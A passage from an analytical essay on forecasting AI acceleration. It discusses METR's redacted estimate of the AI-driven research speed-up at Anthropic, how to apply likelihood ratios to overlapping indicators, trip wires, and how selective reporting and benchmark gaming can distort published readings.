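The index also consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and is less sure about broader, vaguer ones. The result is consistent with either a narrow or a general acceleration. The estimate could also be too low, because METR saw some growth rates increase further in recent months, and growth in AECI has at times understated how much more useful new models were in practice. On balance the evidence favours a real acceleration at Anthropic, but its size is much less certain than the figure of 1.9 suggests.

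Outsiders can't check most of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where they relied on hidden evidence. It acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement far more than is ideal. Researchers at both organizations were also unsure how to combine the hidden evidence into an overall assessment, so access to it would not have been enough to resolve the question.

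Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that fully explaining what drives the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and help other companies go faster, which would increase the risks that concern METR. This is a reasonable argument for hiding methods, but a weaker one for hiding overall figures such as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, which reveal little about how a company achieved them.

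### Anthropic's earlier statements and the replies

METR's estimate is higher than those Anthropic had published in the preceding months. In its public risk report of August, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In September, the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimate of at least 1.5.

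METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference between 1.97 and "not yet 2" is far smaller than the uncertainty in either, but it matters because readers of the public version could have taken the effect to be clearly below a doubling when Anthropic wasn't sure.

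The exact level also matters for Anthropic's safety rules, which include an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed in a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra went further, judging from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed the line the policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

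Forecasters had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, and argues that people who now change their minds sharply had given too little weight to what AI companies were saying. But those companies had commercial reasons to describe their tools as powerful, so it was sensible to wait for an outside check.

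McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including how the company stands against its safety policy. The economists' list of missing data is a good standard for judging that analysis. They most want to know how fast algorithmic efficiency grows inside the companies, how research spending is divided among people, data, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

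## How far each reading should move a forecast

Forecasters can't inspect most of METR's evidence about Anthropic, but they must still decide how much it should change their forecasts. They can make that decision explicit by stating the rival hypotheses precisely and then using likelihood ratios. For example, "steady progress" could mean that the best ECI score rises by about 14 points over the next year, as it has each year since late 2024, and "acceleration" could mean that it rises by at least 21. A real forecast would also need hypotheses for a slowdown and for increases between those two.

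Suppose a forecaster gives acceleration a 30% chance, which is odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43. A reading that is twice as likely under acceleration as without it doubles the odds to 0.86, a probability of 46%. If a second reading of the same strength is independent of the first, it doubles the odds again to 1.71, a probability of 63%. If it only repeats the first, as when two newspapers report the same benchmark score, the probability stays at 46%.

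Most pairs of readings fall between these extremes, so the forecaster has to ask how likely the second reading was, given the first:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

Suppose each of two readings has an 80% chance of being high under acceleration and a 40% chance under steady progress, but half the time the second repeats the first. After a high first reading, the chance of a high second one is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% under acceleration and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% under steady progress. A high second reading then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.29, and it raises the probability of acceleration from 46% to 52%.

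Low readings should move the forecast too. A forecaster who would raise the estimate after a high reading but explain away a low one isn't using the indicator as evidence. In this example, a low first reading is three times as likely under steady progress as under acceleration (60% against 20%), so it should cut the probability of acceleration from 30% to 12.5%.

### Where the indicators repeat each other

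Algorithmic efficiency and the capability indexes overlap the most. Some efficiency estimates come from benchmark scores, so if developers tune their models to the tests, both readings rise. A forecaster who treats them as separate evidence then counts the same error twice. Gains from synthetic data also show up in most efficiency estimates.

Adoption is less independent of the other signs than it looks. Customers don't pay for benchmark scores, but one good model from Anthropic can raise the capability index, the company's revenue and its employees' opinion of their own productivity within a few months. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) lists four groups of signs to watch: research breakthroughs, product releases, deployment across the economy and financial markets. Financial markets also repeat the other signs, because share prices reflect what investors believe,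 and investors read the same benchmark results as everyone else.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, ran into this problem in August 2026. It forecasts when AI will be so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group used to base the date on METR's time horizon, then added coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies) and the leading developer's revenue. All three measures gave similar dates, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, was struck that they had done so "independently".

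The dates from the model's three versions are only partly independent. Each version converts its measure into a required level of effective compute, and all three use the same forecast of how fast effective compute will grow. If that growth slows unexpectedly, all three dates will be too early. The same three people also guessed the parameters for every version. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the parameters.

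A simplified version of the uplift forecast shows how much the milestone's date depends on those guesses. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently makes coding twice as fast (an uplift of 2), that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubles every five months, and that the milestone corresponds to an uplift of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Reaching the milestone would take 13 months if current uplift were 4, as Anthropic's employees reported in April, and 44 months if it were 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible value.

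The doubling time is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 doubled about every two months. Kokotajlo lengthened this to five months, partly because one model was above the long-term trend and partly in deference to colleagues. He argues that employees' optimism wouldn't distort the growth rate much unless it had increased over time, but part of the rise may come from a change in sample and method. The 1.25 is a median among employees chosen for their heavy use of Claude Code, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey.

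### Readings that would matter

The table lists readings that should raise, lower or barely affect the probability of acceleration. The likelihood ratios are judgements, since there are too few past cases to measure them. A ratio of 4 raises a 30% prior to 63% and a ratio of 3 raises it to 56%, while a ratio of ½ lowers it to 18% and a ratio of ¼ lowers it to 10%.

| Indicator | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it | Should leave it alone |
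|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | The yearly factor keeps rising under one method while compute grows no faster (4) | The factor falls under one method while compute grows as before (¼) | A higher factor from a new method or a different set of models (1) |
| Synthetic data | A large model gains as much from its own checked output in the third round as in the first (3) | The gain disappears in large models or after one round (½) | A vendor's record data multiplier against a weak baseline (1) |
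| Agents in ordinary firms | The same firms hand over much longer jobs than a year before, with no more failures (2) | Firms try long jobs, then take them back because agents fail (½) | More firms report using agents (1) |
| Agents in AI companies | Outside assessors find that models improve faster for a second year, and compute doesn't explain it (4) | Models improve at the old pace although agents do much more of the research (¼) | A higher share of code written by AI (1) |

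The favourable ratio is lowest for ordinary firms because growing trust in existing agents could produce the same reading. The unfavourable ratio for synthetic data is mild because the evidence on repeated rephrasing already suggests that gains fade.

A forecaster shouldn't multiply the ratios in the column of favourable readings, because the four readings share causes. If all four occurred, the product would be 4 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 96, which would raise a 30% prior to 98%. Counting one of the strongest readings in full and giving the other three a ratio of 1.3 each produces a combined ratio of about 8.8 and a probability of 79%. The figure of 1.3 is another judgement, but using it is closer to the truth than treating the readings as independent.

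A forecaster can also count a reading twice if it already influenced the prior. Someone who set the prior at 30% because of METR's 1.9-times estimate for Anthropic can't then use that estimate as a new reading.

### What forecasters said would change their minds

Writing predictions down in advance helps keep forecasters from choosing ratios to suit the result. Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (January 2025) describes a slow and a fast path to AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity. Forecasters can now compare both paths with almost two years of events.

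On the slow path, AI makes especially little progress on problems that take people more than a few hours. Even by 2035, it has at most doubled the speed of researchers looking for the next breakthrough. This scenario already looks too pessimistic, given METR's newest time horizon and the speed-up METR found at Anthropic.

The fast path has come true only in part. Newman expected synthetic data to work so well that computing power could replace both scarce text and some human talent. He also expected spending on data centres to keep growing geometrically and agents to become truly useful in 2026. Spending has grown that fast, and programmers have taken up agents in large numbers. But the fast path also required the training methods that work for mathematics and programming to extend to tasks without clear right answers, and METR's results on open-ended tasks suggest they have done so only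 to a limited degree.

Newman's fast path also requires at least one breakthrough a year on the scale of the first reasoning models, preferably including one that lets models keep learning from experience. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report that Newman helped to write, still listed this kind of learning as something AI systems couldn't do in January. Newman had expected major progress on nearly all his signs by the end of 2026. Events so far are therefore stronger evidence against his slow path than for his fast one.

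A low adoption rate can have a likelihood ratio (fast progress versus slow) near 1 or well below it, depending on the reason firms give for not using AI. If laws or entrenched interests are stopping them, progress can still be fast, provided the same barriers don't hold back AI companies. If the main obstacle is inertia, AI may not yet be flexible enough to fit into people's work the way a new employee does, which would suggest slower progress.

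Newman thought the most important sign was how much AI speeds up AI research, but doubted that outsiders could see it. Ajeya Cotra's list, as Mogensen and Stockton summarize it, is largely meant to make it visible. She would watch productivity, code that AI both writes and reviews, and how much high-level decision-making companies hand over to AI. She would also like companies to run randomized trials when they introduce their own tools internally.

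Cotra also recommends the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters predict specific events six months, one year and five years ahead. One question is whether companies will report slower hiring because of AI. Such a panel could supply the probabilities for calculating a likelihood ratio. If members who expect acceleration give an event a 60% chance and members who expect steady progress give it 20%, the event's occurrence would favour acceleration by a ratio of 3, and nobody could adjust that ratio afterwards.

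Most researchers name milestones without probabilities. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty-two of the interviews covered milestones or evidence that would change the researcher's mind. Eight researchers mentioned coding ability, often measured by METR's time horizon. Five mentioned a demonstration of autonomous research, such as an AI system training a 7-billion-parameter model almost without help. Three wanted to see a large increase in researchers' productivity, which one of them put at tenfold.

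AI systems have already reached one of the coding milestones, a 40-hour time horizon. A researcher at a frontier company had guessed that it was five doublings away and, assuming four months for each, would come in spring 2027. METR reported a horizon of about a working week in November 2026, roughly half a year earlier. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which may explain part of the difference.

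Another interviewee would see companies using their most advanced systems only internally as a sign of rapid acceleration. Anthropic had three such models this autumn, but that is weak evidence of acceleration. Half of the 20 interviewees with a clear view already expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves. The most common reasons given were protecting a competitive advantage and a shortage of computing power, and both would apply even if progress were steady.

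Forecasters can also check whether people update as they said they would. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons included newly tested models and a switch to a new version of METR's time horizon. The switch may have improved the forecast, but it corrected an old measurement and gave no new evidence of acceleration.

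When a reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked what would move the dates further, the reply listed three things: a time horizon that clearly grew faster than exponentially, a solid trend in coding uplift, and revenue from AI coding close to the combined income of all software engineers. By August, the group had added uplift and revenue to its model, and its dates moved only slightly earlier. This small shift was reasonable because the new measures mostly agreed with what the forecasters already believed.

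### When rival theories predict the same data

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, brought experts together to discuss how far AI could automate its own development. The experts disagreed, and Toner and colleagues conclude in the workshop report that new data may not settle the matter, because each side can explain contrary evidence.

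The report describes four ways automation could proceed. In an explosion, AI overcomes each bottleneck and progress keeps speeding up. In a fizzle, AI does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep improvement going. In the third, named after Amdahl's law in computer science, the tasks AI can't do limit the speed of the whole process. In the fourth, the "expanding pie", progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

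All four are compatible with AI doing a larger share of research next year, so an increase in that share wouldn't distinguish between them. Failures are just as ambiguous. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, sceptics could see a limit on the models' general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame the software that connected the models to the computer.

Suppose the forecaster divides the 30% for acceleration equally between a temporary speed-up and one that continues. A reading twice as likely under either kind of speed-up as under steady progress lowers the probability of steady progress to 54% and raises each kind of speed-up to 23%. The total for acceleration rises from 30% to 46%, but the reading gives no evidence about whether a speed-up would last. METR's estimate for Anthropic is mostly evidence of this kind.

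One reply is that a theory that can explain every result has to spread its probability across them, so it can't give any one result a high probability. If people who expect a lasting acceleration give another doubling of the pace within a year a 60% chance, and people who expect a fizzle give it 20%, a doubling favours the first group's view by three to one. The second group can still explain the doubling afterwards, but they had thought it less likely. The objection is therefore strongest against forecasters who never write their probabilities down.

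Toner and colleagues also suggest observations on which the theories should differ. They rank AI research tasks from engineering up through running experiments and proposing ideas to setting strategy, and recommend tracking how quickly AI moves from one level to the next. Under Amdahl's law, AI should get stuck at some level. If researchers repeatedly have to take on new kinds of task, that would support the expanding pie theory. However, clear data on the highest levels may appear only shortly before full automation. The workshop report identified no benchmarks for the top two levels.

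### Trip wires

Some planners would like to replace probabilities with "trip wires", readings that trigger a response agreed in advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND that was mostly drafted by language models and then checked and revised by people, advises caution about them. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached near-perfect scores on tests that were meant to last for years, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of these events. It is hard to choose a threshold in advance, people dispute what it means when AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

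Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed had similar doubts about "red lines", thresholds that would oblige companies or governments to act. One pointed out that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to detect. Another expected AI to cross some of the proposed thresholds without much consequence.

The review by Sarma and colleagues nevertheless recommends "explicit triggers for reassessment", such as AI that can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or AI systems that substantially automate more than half of AI research. The two recommendations are compatible if a trigger leads only to a review of the forecast and leaves the response open. This also seems better for forecasters, because a fixed date or threshold forces them to look at the evidence again, while the likelihood ratio still depends on how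 the reading came about.

The software trigger shows why the review is necessary. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks with easily checked results than on METR's task collection and similar ones. Multiplying METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 20 would give 240 hours, or six working weeks. AI may therefore have crossed the threshold early in 2026 for easily checked software projects and still be well below it for others.

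Redwood Research's forecaster could treat this as a matter of degree, whereas an automatic rule would have to count it as either a yes or a no. He had expected a gap of only about 4 times, and the larger gap was one reason he went from expecting slightly slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 to expecting considerably faster progress.

### Who gains from a reading

People who publish readings often benefit from them. Signs of acceleration help a developer raise money and benefit its existing investors. Toner and colleagues warn that companies may share information selectively to support a story that attracts investment, and some of the sceptics whom Field and colleagues interviewed thought AI companies had reason to exaggerate. But companies can also have reason to understate a reading, because a high one may bring them closer to a threshold in their own safety policies or invite regulation.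 Forecasters therefore can't correct for incentives by always lowering the number.

Selective publication can make a high reading almost uninformative, even if it is accurate. Suppose a company makes five independent measurements, each with the same chance of being high as before (80% under acceleration, 40% under steady progress), and publishes only the highest. The chance of at least one high result is 1 − 0.2⁵, or nearly 100%, under acceleration, and 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%, under steady progress. The likelihood ratio falls from 2 to 1.08, so a high published result raises a 30% probability of acceleration only to 32%.

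A measure can also lose its value because people watch it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick on a public leaderboard but released a substantially different version to the public, according to Sarma and colleagues. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's results. OpenAI's access doesn't prove that it trained on the problems, but it makes a high score easier to explain without a gain in general ability.

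The readings in the table would be subject to the same pressure. If investors rewarded companies for long delegated jobs, a vendor could encourage customers to combine ten short jobs into one.

Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that manufacturers worked to meet. In AI, a forecast of acceleration can attract money for more chips, which allow larger training runs that raise capability scores. That acceleration would be real, but it wouldn't show that algorithms or automated research had improved.

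Cotra's proposal that companies publish their highest internal scores on a fixed schedule would remove much of their freedom to choose which results to report. Sarma and colleagues recommend tests that independent organizations keep secret and refresh regularly, which would make the tests harder to train for. Neither measure requires a company to reveal its methods.

Cotra is sceptical of giving the figures only to a government agency, because a small technical staff might struggle to interpret them quickly or raise a credible alarm. Anonymous industry totals might not protect companies, since there are so few companies that people could guess which one was responsible. If companies reported on a public schedule, a missing figure would also be informative, although forecasters would have to consider whether the company was hiding a disappointing result or an alarming one.
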